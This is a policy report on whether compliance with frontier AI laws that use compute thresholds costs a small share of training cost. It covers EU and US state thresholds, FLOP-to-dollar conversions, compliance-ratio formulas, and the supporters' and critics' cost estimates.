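# Compliance cost as a share of training cost for AI models above compute thresholds

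## Thresholds, training costs and the ratio between them

Several artificial intelligence laws cover only the largest models, as measured by the amount of computation used to train them. The threshold is 10^25 arithmetic operations in the European Union and 10^26 in California, New York and Illinois. A 2024 California bill and the first version of New York's law covered a model only if that computation also cost more than $100 million. Supporters of these laws often argue that a developer who can pay for a training run of that size can also pay for the safety documents, tests and reports that come with it. Opponents answer that compliance costs more than supporters assume, and that the price of a training run is a poor guide to what a company can afford. Both sides are arguing about the ratio of compliance cost to some measure of the developer's spending.

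### Training compute and why lawmakers count it

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers that a computer gradually adjusts while it processes text and other data. Every adjustment takes many additions and multiplications. Each of these is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of operations its developer used to train it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. Training compute is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second, because the two have similar abbreviations.

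Lawmakers care about total training compute because it correlates with what a model can do. Researchers have found regular mathematical relations, known as scaling laws, which show that models make fewer errors when developers use more compute, along with more data and a larger model. The link to practical abilities is rougher. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely add or multiply until the ability appeared rather abruptly at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from how test answers are scored. Compute still gives a rough forecast of a model's abilities before the model exists and can be tested.

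A compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which a law's duties apply, also has practical advantages. Developers can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, outsiders can check it afterwards, and training any model requires compute. The article adds an economic reason. Runs near the frontier cost millions of dollars and usually need specialised hardware, so a high threshold leaves out small companies, universities and individual researchers. California's legislature gave much the same reason in the findings of its 2025 law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It wanted to follow the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The legislature also acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks later, and that the state may then need further legislation.

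Training compute is an imperfect proxy for a model's ability. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that this progress has the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. Improvements made after the main training run can also add substantial ability with little compute. The article therefore recommends using the threshold as a filter to identify models that need a closer look, and having a procedure for revising it.

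Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on which compute is counted, and there is no agreed standard. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, in which the model learns from a broad body of data. The EU counts cumulative compute, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. California, New York and Illinois count the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A model listed just under 10^26 in a public database may therefore exceed that threshold in law.

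### The rules and their present status

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 contained the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. It required reporting at 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. According to Clark's *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, companies above the threshold had to notify the federal government and share details of their testing. President Trump revoked the order on taking office.

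The European Union adopted its own threshold in June 2024. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and therefore to pose systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities or impact, and can change the threshold by delegated act as algorithms and hardware improve.

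California's Senate Bill 1047 combined a compute threshold with a cost threshold. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the June 2024 version of the bill. That version covered a newly trained model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and those operations would cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud computing when training began. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, and only the legislature could have changed the cost threshold. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

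Its successor, SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but sorts developers by annual revenue instead of training cost. New York later adopted the same approach, but the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act still used training cost when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, that version covered models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute, and applied to developers who had spent more than $100 million in aggregate on training such models. The aggregate test mattered for distilled models, which a developer trains on the output of a larger one, because those came under the act at only $5 million each. A single model above the $100 million threshold already met the test.

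An amendment then replaced the spending threshold with a revenue threshold taken from California law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Illinois copied the definitions almost word for word in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Governor JB Pritzker signed that bill on 6 July 2026, as the National Law Review reports.

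| Rule | Test for the model | Test for the developer | Status in early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP, cumulative (a presumption) | None | In force | EU AI Act |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 FLOP; 10^23 for mainly biological sequence data | None | President Trump revoked it on entering office | Clark |
| California SB 1047 (June 2024 version) | More than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million at market cloud prices | None | Governor Newsom vetoed it | California Assembly Committee |
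| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 | AGORA |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed | More than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million; or a distilled model above $5 million | More than $100 million in aggregate compute spending | Amendment replaced these tests before they took effect | Mondaq |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 FLOP | Extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Morrison Foerster |
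| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start in 2028 | National Law Review |

New York has opened its registration portal, and large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Sources differ on the Illinois start dates. The engrossed bill, which predates final passage, sets 1 January 2028 for the safety framework and the audit but gives no separate start date for transparency reports or incident reports. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says both kinds of report also start in 2028. The difference matters most to developers with less than $500 million in revenue, because these reports are the duties they owe.

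The list may change soon. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and annually after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of developer. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on the first year of SB 53 (Ziosi et al., 2026), still treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the decisions California faces as it begins to implement the law. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), Governor Newsom has also asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification, which SB 53 does not include. A new audit requirement would raise compliance costs for developers above the thresholds without changing the thresholds themselves.

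The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would also use the 10^26 threshold. As introduced in July 2026, it would have stopped states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, now proposes to let stricter state laws stand. She may proceed without her Republican co-author, according to a report relayed in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 2 December there was still no comprehensive federal AI law (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

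### What each tier owes

The three state laws use the same terms. A frontier developer is a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun such a run and intends to finish it. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic version needs only a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the intended uses and a few similar items. A developer can include it in the system card, the technical description that many companies already publish with a model. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, including deaths or injuries after a loss of control over a model. The deadline is 15 days in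 California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, but 24 hours in all three states if someone's life is in immediate danger.

Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers. They must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect unreleased models from theft and use outside evaluators. They must review the framework at least once a year. Their transparency reports must summarise the risk assessments behind each release, and they must regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of risks from internal use of their models, by default every three months. New York and Illinois also require a disclosure statement and a payment. Only Illinois requires a yearly audit by an independent third party with expertise in the safety of such models.

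A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue owes only part of the duties, very likely the cheaper part. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the transparency report requirement applies to smaller firms once they meet the definition of a frontier developer. Their legal exposure is lighter than the list of duties suggests, because the civil penalties in her summary of SB 53 apply to large frontier developers. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* describes New York's main penalties the same way.

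Article 51 of the EU AI Act has no revenue tier. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold, must assess and mitigate risks, test the model using state-of-the-art methods, report serious incidents, secure the model and disclose its energy consumption. SB 1047 had no revenue tier either. Any developer above both its compute and cost thresholds would have needed a written safety protocol, the ability to shut the model down and, from 2028, a certificate from an accredited auditor.

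### From operations to dollars

A threshold set in FLOP does not specify a training cost in money. The usual conversion comes from Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who calculated it in March 2024 for the H100, then Nvidia's latest AI chip.

The H100's data sheet gives 3,958 trillion operations a second in an eight-bit number format. That figure assumes a hardware shortcut that is generally of no use in training, so Clark halves it and rounds to 2 × 10^15. Because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, he assumes they do useful work at 40% of their theoretical speed, a little below the 46% or so that Google claimed for its PaLM model. He assumes a rent of $2 per chip-hour, which presupposes a bulk discount. Finally, he multiplies by 1.5 because developers have to repeat parts of training runs after bugs and hardware failures.

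| Step | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Useful operations per chip-hour (2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600) | 2.88 × 10^18 | 2.88 × 10^18 |
| Chip-hours needed | 3.47 million | 34.7 million |
| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | $6.94 million | $69.4 million |
| Cost with the 1.5 allowance | $10.4 million | $104 million |

For a sense of scale, 34.7 million chip-hours would keep 16,000 chips busy for about 90 days (own arithmetic, before the allowance for failures).

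The estimated cost depends on the hardware. For the A100, Nvidia's previous chip, Clark assumes a 16-bit format, 60% efficiency and $0.80 an hour, and gets $119 million for 10^26 operations before any allowance for failures, compared with $69 million for the H100. The difference would have mattered under SB 1047, which would have covered only runs that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million. At Clark's $2 an hour and without the allowance, a run just over 10^26 on H100s costs well under $100 million, so the bill would not have covered it. The run reaches $100 million only at about $2.88 per chip-hour (own arithmetic, with his speed and efficiency). The bill used the average market price of cloud computing, which may well have been higher than a bulk rate, and left the assessment to the developer's reasonable judgement.

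All of these are 2024 prices. The calculation is easier to update as a formula for p, the price of one operation:

p = 1.5 × h ÷ (3,600 × s × u)

Here h is the hourly rent of a chip, s its theoretical speed in operations per second and u the share of that speed that becomes useful work. Clark's inputs give p ≈ $1.04 × 10^-18, or roughly one dollar for every 10^18 operations. Updating p requires the speed and rent of the same chip, since a chip that is twice as fast and rents for twice as much leaves p unchanged. With Clark's other assumptions held fixed, each dollar of hourly rent adds about $52 million to the cost of a 10^26-operation run, which would cost $156 million at $3 an hour and $208 million at $4. These rents are illustrative, and the costs are this report's own calculations. They don't show how much the price of an operation has changed since 2024, which affects any argument that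 relies on the $104 million figure.

Based on the two totals, Clark expected the EU to have to supervise far more companies and systems than its legislators had anticipated. In early 2024 very few companies had probably spent $100 million on a single training run, but many had spent more than $10 million, and he guessed that the French developer Mistral was among them with Mistral Large. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, written after the Illinois signing in July 2026, counts only a handful of models above the American threshold of 10^26 but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

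The June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have let California recover penalties of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a $104 million training run, those limits come to roughly $10 million and $31 million (own arithmetic, counting only the cost of compute for the final run). SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, regardless of the model's cost.

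### The compliance ratio

With a price per operation in hand, the supporters' argument can take an exact form. The compliance ratio is the cost of complying with a law divided by a stated budget. Unless someone names another budget, it is the cost of the final training run, the run that produces the released model, without the experiments and failed runs before it:

R = C ÷ (F × p)

C is the compliance cost in dollars, F is the number of operations in the run, and p is the price of one operation, so the run costs F × p dollars. Clark's p also includes a factor of 1.5 to cover some failures along the way. Without that factor, the run costs a third less and every ratio of compliance cost to training cost is 50% higher.

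Suppose the compliance cost, C, is fixed and does not grow with the size or number of models. Training with ten times as many operations then costs ten times as much, so the ratio of C to training cost falls to a tenth. The table uses Clark's 2024 price and two invented values of C, $1 million and $5 million (own arithmetic; neither value is an estimate of what any law costs).

| Operations in the run | Cost of the run | Ratio if C is $1 million | Ratio if C is $5 million |
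|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | $10.4 million | 9.6% | 48% |
| 10^26 | $104 million | 0.96% | 4.8% |
| 10^27 | $1.04 billion | 0.096% | 0.48% |

If a law applies only to training runs above T operations, the ratio for a covered run cannot exceed C ÷ (T × p), and the developer closest to the threshold has the highest ratio. For the same C and p, this ceiling is ten times as high under the EU's threshold as under the American states'. Compliance stays below 1% of the cost of a run at the American threshold if it costs less than about $1.04 million, and at the EU threshold if it costs less than about $104,000.

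This all assumes that C is constant, but part of it may grow with the size of the model. Writing a framework takes about as much work for a large model as for a very large one. Testing might take more, if bigger models have more abilities to examine and each test takes more compute to run. Suppose C is a fixed amount a plus b dollars for every operation. The ratio is then a ÷ (F × p) + b ÷ p. As models grow, the first term shrinks and the second stays the same, so the ratio approaches b ÷ p for very large runs. Because p is in both denominators, the ratio at a given threshold rises if operations get cheaper while lawyers, evaluators and auditors do not.

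The formula does not include revenue, although the three state laws assign most of their duties by revenue. Two developers that train with 1.2 × 10^26 operations at the same price have the same training cost, even if one earns $50 million a year and the other $50 billion. Their compliance costs differ because only the developer with the higher revenue owes the framework and the Illinois audit. Compliance cost can also rise while training cost stays the same. If a frontier developer's annual revenue rises from $490 million to $510 million, it takes on all the upper-tier duties the following year, for a model it has already trained and paid for.

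## The view that compliance is a small fraction for covered developers

Supporters of compute thresholds seldom set out their argument about cost in full. Pieced together from their speeches, letters and papers, it runs roughly as follows:

Premise 1: Training a model above the threshold costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

Premise 2: Most of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it barely grows with the size of the model.

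Premise 3: That fixed cost is at most a few million dollars.

On this view, compliance costs are a small share of what any covered developer spends on its model. A company that could not afford to comply could not afford to train a model above the compute threshold either, so the law would not cover it.

The conclusion depends on the third premise, which supporters discuss least. A fixed cost can still be large. If compliance cost $30 million regardless of model size, it would equal 29% of the cost of Clark's $104 million training run (own arithmetic).

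### What a covered run costs

Heim and Koessler (2024) give the most careful defence of the first premise in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They list "cost-tracking" among the useful features of training compute, meaning that a model's cost rises with the number of operations used to train it. They estimate a cost of $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. These figures cover only the computing for the final large run, not staff or experiments, and assume that an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which Heim and Koessler call rather optimistic. They also concede that falling compute prices will bring smaller actors above any given threshold.

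On these numbers, the first premise is about right for the American threshold but wrong for the European one, where the same compliance cost is ten times as large a share of the cost of a training run at the threshold. The argument therefore works in Europe only if compliance costs very little or is compared with a broader measure of the developer's spending.

SB 1047 dealt with the problem by adding a cost of more than $100 million to its definition of a covered model, so every newly trained model under the bill would be expensive regardless of the price of chips.

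### The case for SB 1047

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, announced the cost test at a town hall. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said, as quoted in Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. He wanted the bill to be "light touch". Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's sponsors, told the same audience that the bill was aimed at "an extraordinarily small number of companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars" on training.

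Wiener repeated the point on 1 July 2024 in a letter to two start-up investors that opposed the bill, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). He wrote that his wish to avoid covering start-ups had already led to several amendments, including the $100 million requirement. He also argued that the burden would be light because the large laboratories had already publicly committed to the safety testing that the bill would require. In his view the bill also added little liability, since anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer under ordinary tort law and the bill added only a narrow power for the attorney general. In late August, with a vote in the Assembly approaching, he was still calling it a "reasonable, light-touch bill" (Fortune, 2024).

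The campaign for SB 1047 argued in its FAQ, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, that the duties would fall on "an extremely small set of AI developers" and that many leading developers already did similar testing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the same two reasons when it called the requirements "not onerous".

The argument from budget size and the argument from incremental cost apply to different companies. Incremental cost is what a law makes a developer spend beyond what it would have spent anyway. A laboratory with an established testing team has a low incremental cost even if its models are cheap to train. A newcomer just above the threshold may have to build such a team from nothing, and it also has the smallest training budget of any covered developer. For that newcomer, only the budget argument could show that compliance is a small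 fraction of training cost, and it requires a dollar figure for compliance, which neither Wiener's letter nor the campaign's FAQ gives.

Kagan also said that what a developer would have to do would be "proportional to the amount of risk you're seeing", which fits poorly with the second premise. A developer must pay for tests, and if they show that its model could help someone build a biological weapon, it must also pay for safeguards, whose cost nobody can know in advance. Part of the cost therefore depends on what the model can do, and more capable models tend to be larger.

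In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who followed the bill closely, dismissed as "Obvious Nonsense" the idea that a company could spend over $100 million on compute and then claim to be too small for ordinary regulation. But he disliked the cost test, because he thought that requiring models to exceed both a compute threshold and a cost threshold severely weakened the bill. The earlier text had covered models above 10^26 operations, and models of similar ability, regardless of cost. The amendment made it very hard to dispute that covered developers could afford to comply by exempting cheaper models, including any that might turn out to be dangerous.

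His later *Guide to SB 1047* goes through the duties one at a time, which helps in checking the second premise. A company could have written the safety protocol, built the shutdown capability and set up protection against theft largely once, and it would have paid for an audit each year rather than for each model. For each model, it would also have had to assess the risk of catastrophe, publish its test results and notify the attorney general within 30 days of release. So the premise looks reasonable if it means that a model ten times larger would not need ten times the paperwork, but it is less convincing for a developer that releases many models.

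### Later versions of the argument

Belfield (2024) writes that an organisation's capacity to undergo scrutiny probably rises with its resources, and that compliance "would be a small fraction of the overall cost of development". He makes this claim in one sentence of *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a paper about four institutions that might govern frontier AI, and gives no figure or source for it.

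The claim is easier to accept for the runs Belfield has in mind than for those just above today's thresholds. He expects frontier runs to cost billions of dollars and then tens of billions, and he assumes that governments will raise the threshold so that it affects only a few systems. But the regulation he proposes is much more demanding than anything in the state laws. It begins with risk assessments before training and could grow into government approval of individual runs, with security standards that he says no company met in 2024. He argues that the risk assessments would add little cost, since companies already assess risks when they plan a large run. That reasoning doesn't apply to the security standards, because companies would have to build, more or less from scratch, defenses strong enough to stop a foreign intelligence agency.

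*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) applies the same reasoning to companies that modify existing models. If a 10^26 FLOP training run costs about $100 million, then fine-tuning with more than 15% of that compute costs over $15 million, which probably only large organisations could afford.

Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties. In *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (2025), a statement published by the New York State Senate, the RAISE Act's sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, took the signatures as proof that their bill was workable. The signatures do suggest that these companies expected to be able to comply, but they are poor evidence of what compliance costs, because the AI Act binds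 developers whether or not they sign the code.

When SB 53 came before the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the committee added a revenue test of $100 million to the compute threshold "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". According to public information at the time, only OpenAI and xAI exceeded both. Supporters of the bill could then argue that every company it covered was worth billions, and that a developer which already published a safety framework for one state would have little left to do for the next. The final law raised the revenue threshold to $500 million but, as described above, left some duties on frontier developers with less revenue. For those developers, the claim that compliance is a small fraction still depends on the older argument about training cost.

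### The Future Society's estimate

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) is the fullest attempt to quantify the argument. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit that later supported SB 1047, published the memo in December 2023, as the EU institutions approached their final negotiations on the AI Act. The memo concerned Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, which would have required the developer of any "foundation model" to assess and reduce risks with the help of independent experts, test the model throughout development, write technical documentation, and run a quality management system.

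The Future Society assumed a compute threshold, which Article 28b did not have, and calculated the cost of compliance at 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 operations and for GPT-4, which it placed at about 2.1 × 10^25. It used this draft, the most demanding text under consideration, so that the result could serve as an upper bound. It counted only incremental costs, leaving out work that developers already did, such as training their models to avoid harmful speech.

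The Future Society divides compliance cost into three parts, the first of which is internal evaluation. At 10^24 operations, it assumes five extra full-time staff for three months. Three are operations or legal staff, each paid €200,000 a year. The other two are researchers who attack the model to find its weaknesses, each paid €424,906 a year, the highest salary The Future Society found in an Anthropic job advertisement. Together the five cost about €362,500. Evaluation takes a third longer for every tenfold increase in compute, so the team works for four months at 10^25 and 5.3 months at 10^26.

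The second part is external evaluation. Outside experts charge $3,000 a day and work ten days a month, the evaluator adds a flat fee of €30,000, and the developer assigns one and a half of its own staff to help. A one-month evaluation therefore costs roughly €92,000. That is enough for every model except those at 10^26, which need a stricter three-month evaluation costing about €216,000 (own arithmetic from these inputs). Because models that fail need a second attempt, The Future Society multiplies the price to reflect the chance of failure, which it puts at 10% for 10^24, 50% for 10^25, 75% for GPT-4 and 90% for 10^26.

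The last part is €360,000 for documentation and quality management, whatever the size of the model. The figure comes from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which gave up to €30,000 for documenting a high-risk AI system and about €330,000 for a quality management system.

| | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | GPT-4 | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | €483,000 | €508,000 | €644,000 |
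| External evaluation | €101,162 | €137,948 | €160,939 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total compliance cost | €0.82 million | €0.98 million | €1.03 million | €1.41 million |
| Total investment in the model | €60.7 million | €234.5 million | €456.5 million | €1,993 million |
| Compliance as a share of investment | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.22% | 0.07% |

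The totals, and the internal evaluation costs for 10^25 and GPT-4, were calculated for this report from the memo's inputs. The shares are The Future Society's published figures. Its components for 10^24 add up to 1.36%, which differs negligibly from the published share.

From the first column of the table to the last, compute grows a hundredfold and compliance cost grows by about 72% (own arithmetic). This pattern matches the second premise, but it follows from The Future Society's assumptions about how evaluation time and failure rates grow, so the table illustrates the premise without testing it.

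### What the memo divides by

In its memo, The Future Society divides compliance cost by a budget that covers buying all the hardware for the model, a year of staff, and energy. This budget is much larger than the cost of the final training run, so the memo's shares are not compliance ratios in the default sense.

| € million | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | GPT-4 | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 13.5 | 134.6 | 289.3 | 1,359.7 |
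| Other hardware | 5.8 | 57.7 | 124.0 | 582.7 |
| Staff for one year | 41.4 | 41.4 | 41.4 | 41.4 |
| Energy | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 8.7 |
| Total | 60.7 | 234.5 | 456.5 | 1,992.5 |

The Future Society bases all the figures in the table on GPT-4. Reports say that training it needed between 20,000 and 30,000 A100 chips, and The Future Society assumes 25,000 at $12,500 each. As a check, it takes 70% of the more than $400 million that OpenAI reportedly spent on computing and data in 2022 as the cost of chips, which gives a slightly lower figure of €259 million. It estimates that chips make up 70% of the cost of such a system, and networking and other hardware the rest. (An appendix gives €111 million for the other hardware instead of €124 million, apparently because it used the lower estimate for the chips, but this hardly changes the result.) For staff costs, it uses half of OpenAI's 2022 personnel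 costs. It then scales the hardware and energy costs in proportion to compute and leaves the staff costs unchanged.

Staff costs make up 68% of the investment at 10^24 FLOP and 2% at 10^26 (own arithmetic). At 10^24, compliance's small share depends mostly on the assumption that the developer of a fairly modest model has half of OpenAI's payroll.

The Future Society gives several reasons for using the purchase price. It argues that capital is the real constraint on developers, and that they often could not rent at this scale because cloud providers did not have large enough clusters available. Experts had told it that leading developers frequently bought their own chips. It also thinks comparing compliance with a chip purchase is fair because both are investments, as compliance improves a company's reputation and access to business customers. It ignores any value the chips retain after training,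 and says it does the same for compliance.

The first two reasons are good ones if the question is whether a company can afford to comply. The last is weaker because it counts the full price of the cluster against a single model, which makes the share look smaller than it would over the life of the chips. At 10^26, hardware makes up 97% of the investment, and the developer can reuse it to train the next model or to serve customers, while three quarters of the compliance cost is for evaluating one particular model (own arithmetic for both figures). Measured against Clark's rental price for the final run alone, the shares at 10^25 and 10^26 would be more than twenty times as high (own arithmetic, at the memo's exchange rate).

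### How far the estimate can be trusted

Under the memo's own budget, compliance would remain a small share of the investment at 10^26 operations even if its cost were greatly underestimated. It would have to cost about €20 million, 14 times the estimate, to reach 1%. Ten expert-days a month is rather little for an external evaluation, but ten times as many would only double the total to about €2.8 million, or 0.14%. The margin is much smaller at 10^25 operations, where €2.3 million would be 1% of the investment (all own arithmetic).

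Some of the assumptions are cautious. The Future Society notes that San Francisco salaries are usually two to three times those in the EU, and that the five staff are in addition to developers' existing testing teams.

The omissions, however, lower the estimate. Article 28b also required data governance, cybersecurity and the logging of energy use, none of which has a separate line in the estimate. The Future Society regarded several such requirements as existing practice and pointed out that energy-efficient hardware saves money. Treating the requirements as existing practice may have been fair for OpenAI in 2023, but a newer developer might have had to pay for much of the work.

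The estimate has a bigger gap for models that fail their first external evaluation. The Future Society assumes that nine out of ten models at 10^26 do, and that all of them pass the second. The estimate includes the price of the second evaluation, but not the cost of fixing the model or the revenue the developer loses while it waits. Either could easily exceed the €1.4 million total.

The Future Society also used the memo to recommend stricter binding requirements than those under negotiation, for models from 10^24 operations upwards, "with great confidence that this would not hinder innovation". Anyone can check the memo's arithmetic, which is not true of most other versions of the argument. But these were, in its own words, "back-of-the-envelope calculations", made before any technical standards for Article 28b existed, and they do not justify that much confidence.

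Article 28b never became law. The final AI Act imposes some duties on all general-purpose models but reserves the heavier ones mainly for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The memo's highest estimate, 1.34%, is for a model trained with 10^24 operations, which is now below that threshold. The other estimates are for a set of duties that only partly overlaps with those in the final Act.

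No comparable estimate has been found for the duties that the EU did enact, for its Code of Practice, or for the laws in California and Illinois. The closest estimate for New York comes from Will Rinehart of the think tank AEI, who opposes such laws. He asked several chatbots to read the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or about one full-time employee. At an assumed $200 an hour, that would cost between $214,000 and $562,000, which is 0.2% to 0.5% of Clark's $104 million run (own arithmetic).

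Rinehart offered the figure as a warning against playing down compliance costs, but it is well within what supporters claim. It is weak evidence for either side. In an earlier post for AEI, Rinehart called existing estimates of compliance costs "notoriously unreliable" and tried chatbots as an alternative, but their answers are guesses too. The figure also counts only hours of work, so it excludes the price of the independent audit in Illinois, the only duty in the three state laws that a developer cannot meet with its own staff.

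## The view that costs are understated and smaller firms are exposed

Critics of these laws argue that compliance costs more than officials and supporters assume, and that some companies above the thresholds are neither large nor rich. They also think that penalties under vague rules threaten developers more than paperwork does.

### Startups and the $100 million threshold

Senator Wiener had pointed to the $100 million threshold in SB 1047 as protection for startups. In its 2 August reply to his July letter, Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, called the threshold "largely meaningless" because even early-stage startups had training costs that "routinely exceed this threshold". If that were true, the bill would have covered young companies with little money to spare, and a large training budget would be weak evidence of a developer's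 ability to comply.

The firm's evidence is that many AI startups, including several of its own, had raised well over $100 million from investors to pay for training. But a startup can raise that much without spending it all on compute, or on a single model. Suppose a startup raises $150 million and spends $90 million of it on compute. Half of the $90 million goes on experiments, failed runs and serving customers, and the other half on the final runs of three models, at $15 million each. SB 1047 counted only the compute used to train a single model, so this startup would have been far below the threshold.

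The public record from that time doesn't support the claim either. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the training compute of published models. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its dataset above 10^26 operations. Because SB 1047 also required 10^26 operations, on this evidence it would have covered no model on the market when Andreessen Horowitz wrote. The dataset leaves out unannounced models and could have missed a run then in progress. Even so, it is hard to believe that early-stage startups were routinely training models of this size in secret before OpenAI or Google had announced one.

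Even leading developers spent less than $100 million on some of their best models. Epoch AI quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train".

In its letter, Andreessen Horowitz also counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and, on outside estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4. None comes from an early-stage startup. The firm also misread the bill, which used 3 × 10^25 as the figure for fine-tuning a model it already covered, whereas Google, Meta and OpenAI had trained these three from scratch.

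The firm had a better argument about the future. It noted that fewer than 10 models had used more than 10^23 operations in 2021 and more than 40 in 2023, and cited the export controls of the 1990s, which defined a "supercomputer" by a speed that any smartphone now exceeds. This objection is weak against SB 1047, because cheaper computing does not push a cheap model over a threshold set in dollars, but much stronger against the laws that California, New York and Illinois have since adopted, which have no cost threshold for the model.

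The firm's point about lawyers is also worth taking seriously. It wrote that large software companies have "armies of lawyers", while startups must hire outside counsel, and even well-funded ones spend most of their money on compute. In an invented example, a developer has raised $150 million and spent $110 million on one training run. A $1 million compliance bill would be 0.9% of its training cost but 2.5% of its remaining money. The only support the firm cites is a news report on OpenAI's losses, and OpenAI can afford lawyers. The argument fits a young company that spends nearly all its money on one very large run, but the letter does not name one.

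### How many hours compliance takes

The chatbot estimates mentioned above, of 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year under New York's RAISE Act, come from Rinehart's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), as do estimates of 280 to 1,600 hours for each later year. They are based on the June 2025 version of the act, which required regular third-party audits, annual reviews of safety protocols and five years of record-keeping.

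The dollar cost of compliance depends as much on the hourly wage as on the number of hours. The table calculates the cost using the $200 wage assumed earlier and three rates from Rinehart's previous work for AEI, then compares each result with $100 million, the act's cost threshold at the time. All calculations are this report's own.

| Hourly rate | Basis for the rate | First year | Each later year | First year as a share of $100 million |
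|---|---|---|---|---|
| $56.40 | Official California blend of clerks, compliance officers and lawyers | $60,000–$158,000 | $16,000–$90,000 | 0.06%–0.16% |
| $148 | Market rate for cybersecurity consultants | $158,000–$416,000 | $41,000–$237,000 | 0.16%–0.42% |
| $200 | Assumption | $214,000–$562,000 | $56,000–$320,000 | 0.2%–0.6% |
| $395 | Market rate for front-end engineers | $423,000–$1.11 million | $111,000–$632,000 | 0.4%–1.1% |

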